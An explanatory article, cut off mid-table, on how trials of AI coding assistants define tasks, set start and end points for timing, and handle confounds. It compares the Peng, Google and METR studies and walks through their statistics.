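# Measuring how much AI coding assistants speed up software development: task definition, timing and confounds

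## How a code change is made and what "faster" can mean

A coding assistant is an AI tool that helps write software. Some assistants only suggest the next stretch of code as a developer types. Others accept a written request, such as a description of a bug, and later return a finished fix. Since 2022, economists, software companies and research groups have studied how much faster developers work with these tools.

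Trials of AI coding assistants have produced very different results. Developers with an assistant took 55.8% less time in a 2023 trial by Peng and colleagues, 21% less in Google's 2024 trial, and 19% more in an early 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Part of the spread comes from the tools, all of which newer ones have since overtaken. Part comes from measurement, because the researchers started and stopped the clock at different points and studied different kinds of work. Following one small code change makes it easier to see how this can happen.

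### One bug fix, from report to release

Suppose a customer reports that an online shop rejects any postcode with a space in it. The team records the problem as an issue, an entry in the project's shared list of tasks, and a developer takes it on. The steps that follow are a common routine, and GitHub, a site where developers store code and work on it together, publishes a guide to them.

The developer first creates a branch, a separate copy of the code for making one change, so that half-finished work can't break the version everyone else uses. The developer then reads the existing code, reproduces the fault, finds the faulty line and edits it, which is the part outsiders picture as programming. Next the developer runs a build, which turns the source code into a program that runs, and then the tests, small programs that check whether the software still behaves as it should. Throughout, the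 developer saves the work in commits, labelled bundles of related changes that anyone can later undo.

When the fix looks right, the developer opens a pull request, a finished change submitted for review before it joins the shared code. (Google calls this a "changelist" and Meta calls it a "diff".) Automatic checks run on it. A colleague reads the code, comments on particular lines and may ask for changes, which the developer makes on the same branch. Once the colleague approves, the merge adds the change to the shared code. If someone else has altered the same lines in the meantime, the developer has to resolve the conflict first. The customer still can't type the space until the team puts out a release (a packaged version of the program with a number and a list of changes), which may not happen for days.

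Some of these stretches are work and some are waiting. Suppose the fix takes the following (invented) times:

| Step | Time | For the author |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue, reproduce the bug, find the cause | 50 min | work |
| Edit the code | 20 min | work |
| Build and run the tests | 10 min | waiting |
| Write up the pull request | 10 min | work |
| Automatic checks | 20 min | waiting |
| Until a reviewer is free | 18 h | waiting |
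| The review itself | 15 min | waiting (work for the reviewer) |
| Answer comments, adjust the code | 15 min | work |
| Second round of checks, approval, merge | 3 h | waiting |
| Until the next release | 5 days | waiting |

The author works for 95 minutes, and 23 hours and 20 minutes pass between the start and the merge. A tool that only halves the editing time saves ten minutes, which can correctly be described as 50% of the editing time, about 10% of the author's working time, or less than 1% of the time to merge.

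Some of the metrics that companies routinely track would miss time saved on editing. *MetricSynth* (2025), a framework for collecting such metrics, defines "PR cycle time" as the median time from opening a pull request to merging it, and "lead time for changes" as the median time from a commit to its arrival in the live product. If the developer commits only once the fix is written, both measurements start after the edit is finished, so a faster edit would change neither.

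The true start of a change is also hard to determine. *Understanding What Software Engineers Are Working on* (2020) notes that activity logs can miss the early phase, when a developer is reading documentation or querying a database and there is no change yet to link the activity to. The paper also charts a few days of one developer's work, with several changes open at once. So the 18 hours before the review aren't all idle, because the author sleeps and then works on something else.

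### Time per task, tasks per week, and productivity

One basic measure is time per task, or how long a defined piece of work takes from start to finish, compared between work done with AI and without it. The other is throughput, the number of items, usually merged pull requests, that each developer finishes per week.

Time per task and throughput are inversely proportional if the developer's coding hours and the size of tasks stay fixed and tasks are done one at a time. A developer who spends 20 hours a week on two-hour coding tasks finishes ten. If AI cuts each task to 1.6 hours, the same 20 hours yield 12.5. But if the developer spends the saved hours in meetings, time per task falls by a fifth and throughput doesn't change. If the developer starts splitting the same work into smaller pull requests, throughput rises even though the work gets no faster. Working on several tasks at once can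 also raise throughput, even if each task takes longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's researchers as often running several agent sessions at once.

Both measures are about velocity, the speed at which changes reach a stated end point, rather than productivity. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, defines productivity as "value produced" divided by "money spent" and stresses that delivery speed is only one component. If two equivalent teams build the same software, the one that delivers first is more productive, but the comparison no longer works if the faster team is building something nobody wants. Spending also matters now that the tools can be expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports AI researchers spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. A tool that doubles velocity at that price might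 not raise productivity.

Activity counts are even further from value. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026), a study of Copilot use among developers with disabilities, counts commits before and after adoption but treats the count as one measure among several, because commits can rise while quality falls. Developers seem to take a similar view. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), participants most often defined productivity as time saved. Others named the number of tasks they closed in a day or a sprint (a fixed planning period, often two weeks), and some named quality, judged by how often problems turned up later and how many rounds of review a change needed.

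### Three generations of tools

Successive tools have taken over the work in different rows of the table above. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts the tools into three generations.

Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, became widely available in June 2022 with GitHub Copilot. The developer still accepts or rejects each suggestion, so the tool mostly shortens the time spent editing. Chatbots followed after ChatGPT launched that November. Developers first pasted code into and out of a separate window, and from September 2023 they could use chatbots inside their code editors. Demirer and colleagues leave chatbots out of the scheme because people use them for many things besides code.

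Interactive agents came in early 2025. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a large language model (the kind of AI that produces text and code) running in a loop. It takes an action, such as editing a file or running the tests, receives the result as new input, and continues until it treats the task as complete. An interactive agent takes over editing, building and testing from the developer, who instead watches the edits and approves or corrects them.

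An autonomous agent works on a task alone until there is a result to review. GitHub launched one on May 19, 2025. A developer assigns it an issue as they would assign one to a colleague. The agent starts up on a cloud machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and puts its commits in a draft pull request, and the developer gets a notification. In the postcode example, this turns most of the author's 95 minutes into waiting. The author's remaining work is mainly reviewing someone else's code, which used to be the colleague's job. Timing methods that made sense for autocomplete therefore make much less sense for agents.

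The last two generations overlap, since Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run either way. Autonomous work is no longer rare. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites Li and colleagues, who counted over 456,000 pull requests that five leading agents opened across more than 61,000 projects in six months.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, by METR's November measurements, the best agents in late 2026 could finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, though they still fell short of people on work that called for judgment. Their ability is also uneven. Udinmwen reports OpenAI figures in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

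### The time nobody observes

The underlying question in all of these studies is how long a task would have taken the same person without AI. If that time is T₀ and the time with AI is T₁, the time ratio is r = T₁/T₀, and a value below 1 means AI is faster.

Nobody can observe both numbers for the same change. A developer who has just fixed the postcode bug with AI can't fix it again without AI, because they already know which line to change. A colleague could try, but would know the code better or worse. Last month's bug isn't a fair comparison either, because it was a different task. The developer's estimate of T₀ is a guess, and often a flattering one. One participant in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* described finishing a job in half an hour that had been scoped at several days to a week. That may well be a huge speed-up, but it is measured against a forecast,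 and software forecasts are notoriously bad.

Comparing a whole company before and after it adopts AI has another problem. Shore observes that managers who bring in AI tend to make other big changes at the same time, simplifying how requests reach developers and putting business experts in closer touch with them. Those changes would speed up software development even without AI. They are confounds, meaning influences other than the tool that could produce the measured difference.

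Assigning the tool at random gets around most of this. In a randomized controlled trial, something like a coin toss decides which developers, or which tasks, get AI. The toss doesn't depend on the task or the developer, so with enough tosses the hard tasks and skilled developers are spread about evenly across the two groups, as are any differences nobody recorded. The gap between the two groups' averages is then the effect of the tool plus luck, and the luck shrinks as the trial gets larger. The trial estimates an average effect over many tasks, which is usually what a company wants to know, but it doesn't give T₀ for the postcode bug.

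Shore recommends randomizing by task rather than by developer, so that each developer's work with AI is compared with their own work without it. Some developers spend half their day teaching others while some concentrate on their own work, and this comparison keeps that variation out of the result. Randomizing by task also mixes the two kinds of task together in time, so a reorganization halfway through affects both.

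"Without AI" is becoming harder to define as a condition. Shore suggests that in practice the choice may be between a lot of expensive AI and a little cheap AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) has no group working without AI. Participants got one of two Anthropic models at random, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. That time ratio of 0.55 measures the gain from a newer model over an older one. The gain over no AI would presumably be larger.

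### Putting results on one scale

Some researchers report time saved and others report extra work done, and the two measures give different percentages for the same speedup. If tasks take r times as long, a developer completes 1/r times as many in the same hours.

| Published result | Time ratio r | Work rate 1/r | A ten-hour job takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55.8% less time | 0.442 | 2.26 | 4.4 h |
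| 21% less time | 0.79 | 1.27 | 7.9 h |
| 19% more time | 1.19 | 0.84 | 11.9 h |

The gap between the percentage of time saved and the percentage increase in work rate grows with the effect. Saving 21% of the time means doing 27% more work per hour, and those figures are close enough to confuse. Saving 55.8% means 126% more work per hour, and saving 90% would mean ten times the rate. When a tool slows work down, the percentage increase in time is larger than the percentage drop in work rate. Specialists confuse the two as well. Demirer and colleagues cite METR's early-2025 result as a 19% reduction in productivity, but taking 19% more time means a 16% lower work rate, and a work rate isn't by itself productivity in Shore's sense.

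Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three randomized experiments with autocomplete, covering 4,867 developers, and found that developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks. If their hours stayed the same, the time ratio is 1/1.26, or 0.79, which is the same size of effect as Google's 21% time saving.

The estimate is also imprecise. Published effects usually come with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Cui and colleagues report a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which implies an interval from about 6% to about 46% more tasks. The corresponding time ratios are 0.94, a difference a developer would hardly notice, and 0.68, which saves almost a third of the time.

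Plain averages of time ratios and work rates can contradict each other. Suppose AI halves the time of one task and doubles the time of another. The average time ratio is (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25, which looks like a slowdown, but the average work rate is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, which looks like a speed-up. Converting a time ratio r to a work rate 1/r works for a single ratio but not for a plain average of several. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting back avoids the contradiction, because the result is 1, or no change, for both time ratios and work rates.

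## Where the task starts, where it ends and when it counts as done

Converting two results to a common scale helps only if both cover the same stretch of work, and in this field they usually don't. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers and industry reports on coding assistants and counted 187 different "markers". This is their word for anything researchers take as a sign of productivity or something close to it, from lines of code to reported stress. A typical study used about five.

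Time was the most common kind of marker, but researchers measured even "task completion time" in several ways. Some timed the work and reported minutes or percentage changes. Others asked developers to rate their own speed on a scale, or sorted interview answers by theme. Some studied whole tasks and others parts of tasks, in made-up exercises or in real work. Wittig and colleagues concluded that such findings can usually be compared by direction (faster or slower) but not by size. Measurements that sound interchangeable, such as time to approval and time to merge, can also differ.

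The review probably missed some studies, since the team didn't check the reference lists of the papers they found. But those studies could only add to the list of markers.

In their review *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) argue that the conflicting headline results fit together once you hold the method, scope and time horizon of the measurement constant, and that gains shrink as the measurement covers more of the work. That is plausible, but the studies they compare also differ in their tools, people and code. They suspect that much of the disagreement comes from the difference between new and mature code, but found no study whose design could test this. So it helps to check what the best-known trials timed.

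### A toy server and twelve tests

The 55.8% figure comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). The experiment ran in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot became generally available, so the result describes the earliest autocomplete and is now out of date. The method still matters because other researchers built on it.

Peng and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers through the site Upwork and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. All 95 had to write an HTTP server (the kind of program that answers a browser's request for a page) in JavaScript. It was a toy version that took in a request as text and returned the reply as text, with no network traffic.

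The clock started when a participant received a personal copy of the starting code, which included a task description and twelve automatic tests that participants could see but not alter. They could submit their work as often as they liked, and the system ran the tests and logged the time of each submission. The clock stopped at the first submission that passed all twelve tests. Participants who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the time saved was 21% to 89%.

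This end point is about as clear as one can be, because nobody had to judge whether the work was good enough and the rule was identical for all 95 people. But pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, so participants had a strong incentive to stop as soon as the twelfth test passed. Peng and colleagues didn't examine the quality of the code. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, that a basic server is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the code the model learned from, which would inflate the AI's measured benefit.

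Researchers also have to decide how to treat people who never reach the end point. Only 35 participants in each group completed the task and the survey, so the averages leave out 25 of the 95. The real gap was larger than the reported one if slow programmers were more likely to give up without Copilot, and smaller if they were more likely to give up with it.

One way around this is to fix the time and count who finishes. Participants in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) had 25 minutes, and all ten people who solved every part of their assignment correctly were in the groups with AI. But the follow-up questionnaire had 62 people with AI and 14 without. With groups of those sizes, all ten would come from the AI groups about one time in nine even if AI made no difference. A fixed limit also doesn't show whether someone who ran out of time needed 26 minutes or three hours.

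Another option is to let participants decide when they are done. *Toward Inclusive AI-Driven Development* (2025) timed participants from the start of a task until they submitted a solution, then scored correctness separately, once on the simple examples from the instructions and once on harder cases. This gives a time for everyone who submits, but a quick wrong answer still counts as quick, so the times mean little without the correctness scores.

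### Google's logging task, step by step

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) at Google started from Peng's task and looked for one closer to their company's daily work. In June and July 2024, they recruited 96 full-time Google engineers who knew C++ and had worked at the company for at least a year. All of them trained on three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and a tool that turns a written request into an edit. After the training, the researchers randomly assigned 48 engineers to switch the features on and 48 to switch them off.

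The job was to build a service that takes log messages (records of what a program has been doing) from an invented product and writes them to Google's internal file storage. It went like this:

1. Create a workspace, a private working copy of the code, in the company's code editor.
2. Patch in a prepared changelist, which means loading an existing unfinished change into the workspace. This one had ten files and 474 lines.
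3. Find a way around the unfamiliar code, then edit it and write the missing parts to match the instructions.
4. Update the build files, the data structures and the test files so that they fit the new code.
5. Build the program and run the tests, and keep fixing things until all the tests pass.

Eight engineers tried the task out beforehand, and the researchers expected it to take between 30 minutes and two and a half hours.

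Paradis and colleagues counted the task as complete when all tests passed, but they timed it from when the engineer created the workspace to the last logged interaction with the editor. Within that period, they counted time spent in that workspace and in related tools such as code search.

If the clock stops at an engineer's last interaction with the editor, the recorded time can differ from the time taken to pass the tests. When an engineer passes the tests and then spends ten minutes tidying up, those ten minutes are included. When an engineer starts a final test run and walks away, the clock may stop before the tests have passed. An engineer who gives up halfway also has a last interaction, so the unfinished task still gets a recorded time.

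It is hard to tell from the published numbers how much this matters. The group averages cover the 93 of 96 engineers who finished, but the regression results (the adjusted estimates) are labelled as covering all 96. The shortest recorded time was 4.4 minutes, which seems too short for a finished job. Errors like these mostly add noise. They would bias the comparison only if AI changed what people do around the finish, for example by making them check the code for longer after the tests pass. That is plausible, but the published results don't show whether it happened.

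The Google engineers also had to update the test files as part of the task, whereas Peng's participants couldn't change the tests. In principle, then, a Google engineer could reach the end point sooner by writing less demanding tests. Paradis and colleagues say they didn't explore AI's effect on code quality.

### Why 18 minutes became 21%

The engineers who finished took 96 minutes on average with the AI features and 114 minutes without them, so those with AI took 16% less time. The headline figure is 21%, and another estimate from the same data is roughly a quarter.

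The first reason is how the times were averaged. Times on a task like this are lopsided, with most people taking around an hour or two and one taking 271 minutes, and a few very long times can distort a plain average. So Paradis and colleagues compared the logarithms of the times, which amounts to comparing ratios. On that scale the AI group took roughly a quarter less time before any adjustment, with p = 0.038. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the tool made no difference, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.) In plain minutes the evidence looks weaker, because the 18-minute gap is only about one and a half times its standard error, and chance could easily produce a gap that size.

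The second reason is that the researchers adjusted for differences between the people in each group. Their best-fitting model included how many hours a day people code, how senior they are and how often they use AI tools. In that model the coefficient for AI, which is the change in the logarithm of the time, is −0.24. This gives a time ratio of e^−0.24 ≈ 0.79, or 21% less time. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient runs from −0.51 to 0.03, or from 40% less time to 3% more, and the p-value rises to 0.086.

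The randomized trial's evidence for a speedup is less convincing after adjustment because, by chance, the AI group had more heavy coders. According to the paper, 44% of that group said they spend five or more hours a day coding, against 28% of the other group. Heavy coders took 32% less time on the task than the rest (a coefficient of −0.38), so they account for part of the AI group's lead. An imbalance of 16 percentage points times 0.38 is about 0.06, almost exactly the difference between the unadjusted gap of about −0.30 and the adjusted gap of −0.24. The adjusted estimate of 21% is therefore better than the unadjusted estimate of about a quarter, though the trial is too small to rule out that the features had no effect.

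The two log averages in the paper's text seem to be swapped. The text gives 4.6 for the AI group and 4.3 for the group without AI. Converted back to minutes, those are about 99 and 74, which would mean that AI slowed people down by a third. The average times, the correlation between AI and time (−0.21) and every AI coefficient in the regressions instead indicate that AI made people faster. A researcher who copied the two log averages into a pooled analysis would get the sign of the effect wrong.

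The trial's other findings are all shaky. Each step up in seniority was associated with about 15% less time. Heavy coders seemed to gain more from AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and people who already used AI tools often showed no clear extra benefit. Google was also testing its own tools, as Paradis and colleagues acknowledge, and a separate team did the recruiting.

Google's effect is much smaller than Peng's. Paradis and colleagues think the most likely reason is that Peng's participants were Upwork freelancers, who vary more in skill than Google engineers. They may be right, but the tasks also differed. Peng's participants wrote a small program nearly from scratch, which is the kind of work autocomplete helps with most, while the Google engineers had to navigate ten existing files and keep several kinds of supporting file consistent. The confidence intervals also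 overlap between 21% and 40%, so part of the gap could be noise.

### The work outside the clock

Before the task, Paradis and colleagues asked the engineers how often they used AI in 13 areas of software development. The timed task covered about six of these areas: writing, commenting, debugging, explaining and testing code, and learning a new code base. The other seven were planning, preparing changelists, reviewing code, deploying changes, monitoring, writing documents and collaborating.

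The measured time also excluded working out which problem deserves attention and exactly what the person who reported it wants. Engineers normally do this themselves, but here the researchers had already done it and written down the result. Nobody reviewed the finished code, so the engineers never waited for a reviewer or answered comments, and the code was never released to users.

If the timed part makes up a share s of the whole job and takes r times as long with the assistant, the whole job takes 1 − s(1 − r) times as long, assuming the rest takes the same time. With Google's ratio of 0.79 and a timed part that is half of the job, the whole job takes 0.895 times as long, a reduction of about 10%.

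But that holds only if AI doesn't change how long the other half takes. If that half takes 21% longer, for example because reviewers find more to criticize, the entire gain is lost.

Some evidence suggests that code can pass its tests and still be far from acceptable. METR (2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects that grades AI fixes by running tests. METR paid four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written fixes as if deciding whether to merge them, without knowing who or what had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

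The "roughly half" figure already allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Whether a maintainer would merge a fix is therefore an imprecise end point, and METR reported the AI results as a share of that 68%.

The number comes from models no newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human author would. In a trial like Google's, an engineer works on the AI's code before it is tested and can fix the style along the way. Still, the check shows that code can pass the tests and be far from what the project would accept. A trial that stops timing when the tests pass leaves out the time needed to make the code acceptable.

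Researchers also sometimes look for problems after the end point and find none. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran a two-part experiment in late 2024 with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first part, participants added a feature to a Java web application, and those with an AI assistant took 30.7% less time at the median. In the second part, new participants were randomly assigned code from the first part and extended it without AI. If AI had made the code harder to work with, those who received AI-assisted code should have been slower, but the study found no significant difference between them and the others in either speed or the quality of what they produced.

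That is reassuring for code that developers wrote with the assistants of 2024. It is weaker evidence about code from agents, which finish a change with far less human typing. One follow-up task also can't show what happens to a code base over several years. Borg and colleagues suggest investigating bloat, the buildup of unnecessary code.

### A merge can mean very little

If tests are too early an end point, the merge seems like the natural replacement, because that is when the team accepts the code and GitHub records the time to the second. Many studies of agents use it for that reason. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), for example, measures "time-to-decision", which runs from the creation of a pull request to its merge or its closure without one. A pull request rejected after five minutes therefore counts as a fast decision.

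What a merge means depends on who merges the change. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, examined 2,019 pull requests from public GitHub projects by developers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In 95% of cases the developer who wrote the change also merged it, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. For most of these developers, a merge records their own decision to accept the change, usually without anyone else's approval.

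An end point based on merged pull requests can miss time savings. Hua's main question was whether losing access to a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, lowered the share of pull requests merged within seven days. The share was only 1.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But these developers were already getting well over 90% of their pull requests merged, so a better model could hardly raise that share, even if it saved them hours of work on each change.

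METR's early-2025 trial took place in large open-source projects with high standards, where a merge means that somebody who knows the code was satisfied. Becker and colleagues counted the author's working time up to the pull request plus any work the author still had to do after review. The work after review averaged 9 minutes without AI and 15 with it, a difference that could be chance. Comparing "time to merge" across studies would mix merges like these with merges that had less strict review.

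Measuring speed to merge can also reward skipping tests. According to *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026), agents' pull requests that include tests tend to be larger and to take longer from opening to closing than those without, though OpenAI's Codex was an exception. A team that stopped asking its agents for tests might therefore see faster turnaround for a while.

That study also checked whether the issue behind the pull request was closed after the merge. It usually was, with or without tests, so in this data a closed issue adds little information beyond the merge. A closed issue also does not mean that users have the fix, which in the postcode example was still days away from release.

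### Choosing the end point by the question

Here are the end points side by side. The clock's starting point varies as much as its end.

| Done when | Example | The clock starts when | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | Peng and colleagues | The participant gets a copy of the code | How fast can someone write code to a fixed specification? |
| All tests pass, but the clock stops at the last use of the editor | Paradis and colleagues | The engineer creates a workspace | The same, plus any checking and tidying |
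| The pull request is open | Becker and colleagues, first part of the recorded time | The developer begins work on an issue | How much work does it take the author to have something to show? |
| The change has been through review | Becker and colleagues, total time | The developer begins work on an issue | How much work does it take the author to satisfy the project? |
| Merged, or closed without a merge | *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* | The pull request opens | How quickly does a team decide? |
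| Merged within seven days | Hua | The pull request opens | Does the change get in at all? |
| Issue closed | *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (a share, with no clock) | Does not apply | Does the team consider the request dealt with? |
| Released | "Lead time for changes" in *MetricSynth* | The developer commits the change | How soon do users get it? |

For someone choosing between two tools, timing should end when the tests pass, because the result then doesn't depend on anyone else's schedule. A manager who wants to know how much of the engineers' time a tool frees up should also count the work after review, since redoing a change takes up that time. Opening a pull request is a weaker endpoint because the author alone decides when to do it, and authors using AI may start opening them earlier and leave more for the reviewer to catch.

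For the person who asked for the change, only the release counts, but it is also the hardest end point to learn anything from. By a common rule of thumb, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference if each group has about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² observations, where the standard deviation is the typical spread of the times. In Google's trial, the standard deviation was about 60 minutes and the difference was 18 minutes, so each group would need about 180 engineers. The trial had 48 per group, which would have been more than enough to detect an effect the size of Peng's.

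If the same 18 minutes were still saved at the merge, and the time to merge varied between similar changes by about a day (a modest guess given nights, weekends and busy reviewers), each group would need about 100,000 changes. Measuring up to the release would require even more. This is a large part of why controlled trials stop timing early, and why research on merges and releases relies on the records of thousands of developers.

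The starting point gets much less attention, and agents have made it matter more. Peng and Google both gave their participants a written specification, which was reasonable when the tool's job was to help with typing. But when an agent works alone, writing a precise request is most of what the developer does before the result comes back. A trial that provides the specification doesn't time that work, and neither does a study that starts timing when the pull request opens. To time an agent fairly, a study has to start when the developer first picks up the problem, before anyone has decided how to describe it.

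## Making tasks of unequal difficulty comparable

Even when timing starts and stops at the right points, a comparison can mislead if one group gets harder tasks. Suppose a team fixes 20 bugs, ten with AI and ten without. Each would take two hours by hand, except for one bug in the AI group that would take 15 hours. Suppose also that AI saves 20% of the time on every bug. The bugs fixed with AI then take 158 minutes on average (nine at 96 minutes and one at 12 hours), against 120 minutes for the others. Work with AI appears to take 32% longer, even though AI saved time on every bug.

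Chance differences in difficulty between tasks done with and without AI even out as the number of tasks grows. But developers usually choose their own tools, and their choices can make one group of tasks systematically harder. They may use the strongest assistant for the jobs they dread, or give it the dull jobs and keep the hard ones for themselves. If a developer uses AI for three out of four eight-hour jobs and one out of four one-hour jobs, and it cuts the time for each by 20%, the jobs done with AI average 5 hours and the jobs done without it average 2.75. AI then appears to slow the developer down. Adding a thousand jobs chosen in the same way would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

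### One standard task

If everyone does the same task, difficulty can't differ between the groups. For this reason, Peng gave every participant the same toy server task, and Paradis and colleagues gave their Google engineers the same logging service task. But nobody can do the same task afresh twice, so each person provides only one completion time, either with AI or without it, and the large differences between people add noise to the comparison.

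Standard tasks are also expensive to keep up to date. A forum post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, considers a fixed set of 50 tasks, each taking about an hour with AI, that different engineers redo for each new model. It estimates that this would cost around $10,000 per model, and perhaps ten times that in fields such as cybersecurity, where experts charge more.

The task also has to represent everyone's real work. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, a trial that ran in July and August 2026, addresses some of the objections to Peng's server. Employees of a large Indian IT services firm spent a day on 14 tasks, adding features to an internal application. Nobody had published its source code, so a model can't have learned it from the internet. Participants couldn't see the tests that graded their work, and the trial randomly assigned them to no AI, a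 weaker assistant or a stronger one. Fourteen tasks are much better than one, but they were still short (half an hour each if participants finished them all), already specified by someone else, and set in a single code base that participants may not have known.

### Developers' own tasks, assigned by chance

The realistic alternative is to let developers do the work they would have done anyway and randomly decide, for each task, whether they may use AI. Each developer then supplies times both with and without AI, which removes most of the effect of differences between developers, and researchers don't have to invent realistic tasks.

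Comparing developers with themselves has its own weakness, because work under one condition can affect work under the other. A developer who learns part of the code while working with AI on Monday still knows it on Tuesday, when randomly assigned to work without AI. Becker and colleagues point out that, over a longer period, developers who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. The measured speed-up would then grow because their unaided work had slowed.

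Developers also decide which tasks go on the list. One participant in METR's trial explains in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that some important or daunting tasks never went on it, because random assignment might have ruled out using AI for them. Randomization makes the comparison fair only for the listed tasks.

Even in a trial with a few hundred tasks, random assignment can easily give one group more of the hard ones.

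### Forecasts as a measure of difficulty

Researchers can correct for differences in difficulty by asking developers how long each task would take them without AI, since the person about to do a task is well placed to judge its difficulty. They have to ask before randomly assigning the task to be done with or without AI. A developer who already knows that AI is available will give a shorter forecast, which would then include part of the effect the trial is meant to measure.

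In the example of the 20 bugs, suppose the developer had forecast 15 hours for the nasty bug and two hours for each of the others. Every bug in the AI group would then have taken 0.8 times its forecast, which is the right answer. If the developer had forecast two hours for the nasty bug as well, the forecasts wouldn't have helped. Forecasts correct only for difficulty that people can anticipate, and in software much of the difficulty isn't apparent until somebody is well into working on the code.

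### METR's early-2025 trial

METR's trial used real work, assigned tasks to conditions at random, collected a forecast for every task, and had each developer work in both conditions. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers who contribute regularly to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and about ten years of age, and had strict standards for new code. The developers earned $150 an hour.

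The procedure for each piece of work was as follows:

1. The developer listed real issues that they wanted to deal with, such as bugs and missing features. Each was supposed to take no more than two hours, so developers split bigger jobs into several issues.
2. The developer forecast how long each issue would take with AI and how long it would take without.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue.
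4. If AI was allowed, the developer could use any tool, or none. If not, all generative AI was off limits, including autocomplete based on language models. (Search engines stayed available in both cases.)
5. The developer did the work, opened a pull request, dealt with the reviewer's comments and reported the working time.

One issue concerned a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it returned a separate sentence for every exclamation mark. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. A coin flip assigned the issue to the no-AI condition, and the fix took 24 minutes.

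Because the developers listed their tasks before random assignment, AI couldn't change what counted as one task, as it could in a study that counts finished pull requests.

The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and the average issue took two hours. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in chat and an interactive agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They did most of the work in February and March 2025. These tools were among the leading ones then but are far behind the current ones.

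Issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

### The regression, term by term

The 19% comes from a regression, a formula whose constants the researchers choose so that it fits the recorded times as closely as possible. For each issue *i*:

log T*ᵢ* = α + β·AI*ᵢ* + δ·log T̂*ᵢ* + ε*ᵢ*

- T*ᵢ* is the working time that the issue actually took, including any work after review.
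- AI*ᵢ* is 1 if the coin allowed AI and 0 if it didn't.
- T̂*ᵢ* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, made before the toss. This is the measure of difficulty.
- δ describes how closely actual times follow the forecasts. If δ is 1, an issue with twice the forecast takes twice as long. If δ is below 1, it takes less than twice as long.
- α sets the general level. It also soaks up any shared optimism, because if everyone forecasts half the true time, every logarithm is off by the same constant.
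- β is the effect of AI, which is what the trial is for.
- ε*ᵢ* is everything else that made the issue faster or slower than expected, such as a hidden snag or a bad night's sleep.

If two issues have the same forecast but AI is allowed on only one, the formula gives them the same α and the same δ term. The logarithms of their expected times therefore differ by β, and the times differ by a factor of e^β. In the trial, β is about 0.17, which gives a factor of about 1.19.

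Treating e^β as the ratio of the average times assumes that ε varies in the same way with AI as without it. If AI made times more erratic, with some issues finished in minutes and others delayed by a failed attempt, the ratio would be greater than e^β. Becker and colleagues ran diagnostic checks on the regression and found no cause for concern.

The confidence interval also indicates how much difficulty the forecasts missed. Its width implies that ε has a standard deviation of about 0.6 on the logarithmic scale. Even after the correction for difficulty, roughly two thirds of the issues therefore took between 0.55 and 1.8 times as long as the formula would predict.

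### From 34% to 19%

The forecasts show why simply comparing the average time of the 136 issues with that of the 110 overestimates the slowdown from AI. That comparison gives an average time 34% longer with AI.

| | AI allowed (136 issues) | AI not allowed (110 issues) |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast of the time without AI | 116 min | 106 min |
| Standard deviation of that forecast | 80 min | 63 min |
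| Average forecast of the time with AI | 87 min | 82 min |

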